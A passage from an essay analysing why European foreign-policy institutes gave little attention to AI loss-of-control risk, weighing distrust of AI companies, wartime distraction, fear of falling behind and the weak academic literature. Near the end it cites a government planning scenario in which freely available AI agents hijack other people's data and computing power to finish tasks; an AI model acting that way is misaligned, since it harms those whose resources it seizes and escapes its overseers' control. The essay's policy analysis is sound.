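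If the obstacle was believing the warning, a vivid event or some practice with the systems should have changed more minds than another report. Officials responded quickly to Mythos after years of papers that had predicted such a model, which fits this explanation. But the interviews are weak evidence about Europe, because the people named in them held American posts and OpenAI profits when officials decide they need more experience with AI.

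Pruet and colleagues tried to make the warning easier for naval planners to absorb by giving an example. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the newest American missile submarines could be out of date before the last of them went to sea. The example might well convince an admiral that AI matters, but it presents the danger as a contest between states and leaves out the risk of losing control of AI.

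### Doubts about the messengers

The British officials gave readers a reason to distrust the companies. They wrote that many experts who expected AGI to arrive soon had a commercial interest in it, and that AI companies needed investors to believe their models were powerful. Critics could also object that the companies whose products the summit would examine had helped to suggest it, at a meeting with Sunak in May 2023. Most of the civil-society groups in town for the summit met separately at the British Library, according to CSIS, and some thought powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety.

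A writer at the academic blog Crooked Timber (2023) complained that the summit was concerned with a threat "hundreds of years from now" rather than with people denied state benefits by faulty AI. The criticism about benefits was largely fair, but the timescale was wrong, since several people at the leading laboratories had told British officials that some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years.

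If people distrusted the motives of those giving the warning, this should show in what they wrote, and the distrust should weaken when the warning comes from someone with nothing to sell. Carnegie's two sceptics and the Naumann Foundation wrote about motives at length, so there is written evidence for the explanation in their case. ECFR's papers on AI do not discuss who was giving the warning. Burnham's warning to MPs fits the explanation, since it came from his own testing institute rather than from a company.

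But distrust and acceptance can go together, as they did in Krasodomski's September 2026 article. By then, distrust seems to have influenced people's support for particular remedies more than their belief in the danger.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The open letter of March 2023 came 13 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Hamas attacked Israel less than four weeks before the Bletchley summit. Institutes with small staffs had good reason to write about those wars, and in 2026 they had another in Iran. *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026) begins with war in Europe and a closed strait, and presents technological change as one part of a "perfect storm". In August Maddox (2026) and her colleagues advised the government to concentrate its defence programme on the Euro-Atlantic region and to decide soon how to fund its promise to spend 3.5% of GDP on defence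 by 2035.

The institutes published no less about AI overall during the wars, which suggests that the wars had not used up their attention. ECFR continued to write about chips and cloud services, SWP about software and RUSI about military AI. Chatham House wrote most about catastrophic risk in 2026, when the crises were at least as bad as in 2023, and titled the autumn 2026 issue of its magazine, *The World Today*, "AI: New frontier or global threat?"

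Mandel's forecasting data also suggest that people could follow the war in Ukraine and become more worried about AI at the same time. Metaculus users estimated how likely each of five dangers was to be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. Their estimate for AI was between 20% and 30% until September 2022 and reached 41% by July 2023. Their estimate for nuclear war changed much less and stood at 33%, despite the fighting and the publicity about nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The figures are rough, because the estimates for the five dangers add up to 109%. The forecasters also didn't have to answer ministers' questions about wartime needs such as ammunition.

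Some papers probably went unwritten because other issues competed for attention. This is mostly inference, and it is the weakest of the explanations because it cannot account for what the institutes left out of the papers they did write on AI.

### The fear of falling behind

Europe's weakness in AI is the explanation with the most direct support. Papers from ECFR, SWP and the Austrian institute openly discussed dependence on foreign technology, and RAND Europe devoted far more space to that weakness than to loss of control.

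On the whole, institutes in the EU wrote more about dependence than those in London, and the worry grew after Washington froze Anthropic's models, as would be expected if weakness was the reason. InternetUA wrote in July 2026 that the Trump administration had turned control over models such as Mythos into leverage over its European allies. RUSI and Chatham House, in a country with a leading AI laboratory and a well-funded testing institute, gave loss of control more space than ECFR did. They were also much closer to the Bletchley summit and its organisers, which might explain the difference just as well.

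Foreign-policy analysts also find it easier to write about Europe falling behind in AI than about catastrophic risk. They can compare Europe with its rivals and express its shortage of computing power as a percentage, and a minister can respond by announcing a new data centre. This explanation therefore overlaps with the earlier ones about evidence and enemies.

Weakness cannot be the whole reason, because the United States leads in AI and Vance also dismissed safety at the Paris summit. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticises the G7's members for jointly putting innovation and adoption first. A lagging country's fear of dependence can push loss of control off the agenda, and so can a leading country's fear of losing its lead.

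### Whether caution was right in 2023

Another interpretation is that the institutes judged the evidence of 2023 correctly, so there is no difficulty to explain. The British officials had found that AI agents of the time often got stuck in loops, and their experts' estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2025 to never.

Martin also cited a precedent from a decade or two earlier, when governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single devastating attack through computer networks. He wrote that the threat "turned out to be close to non-existent" and that the effort spent on it had drawn attention from the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. His view deserves some weight because he had run the agency that dealt with the consequences. But a false alarm about one technology is weak evidence about the next, and after Mythos his successors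 had better reason to fear a large attack than their predecessors had.

The academic literature would not have reassured a cautious analyst that the warning was well founded. For *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large journal databases in September 2024 for work on existential risk from AI. They found 233 items and closely read the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. Many papers treated machine consciousness as a matter of time without showing how it could arise. Others gave exact probabilities for unique events. One estimated that advances in language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that such an AI system would depend on.

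This is a serious criticism of those papers, and their lack of politics helps to explain why foreign-policy analysts found little in them to use. But it is weak evidence about the danger itself. Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, although they acknowledged that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. They therefore left out company and government tests that never appeared in a journal, and they did their search before the most worrying results came out. They are less careful about politics, writing that Vance's ties to technology investors helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

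The sceptics' literature was not much stronger. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that criticism of the warning appeared particularly in the popular media. An analyst in 2023 would therefore have found weak arguments on both sides and could sensibly have declined to say how likely extinction was.

This defence applies to writers who gave reasons for their doubts, such as O'Shaughnessy, Afina and Lewis, but not to an institute that never mentioned the subject. Martin himself thought that even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk.

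The British officials used the same evidence to write five scenarios for 2030, which they presented as plausible futures for planning rather than predictions. In one, freely available AI agents hijack other people's data and computing power to finish their tasks, while terrorist groups try to use the same tools to make bioweapons. A foreign-policy institute could have done similar work without deciding who was right about extinction.

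Waiting for agreement also has a downside. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of research on the history of the bomb, argues that early disagreement about whether nuclear weapons were an existential threat is one reason governments built them and still have them.
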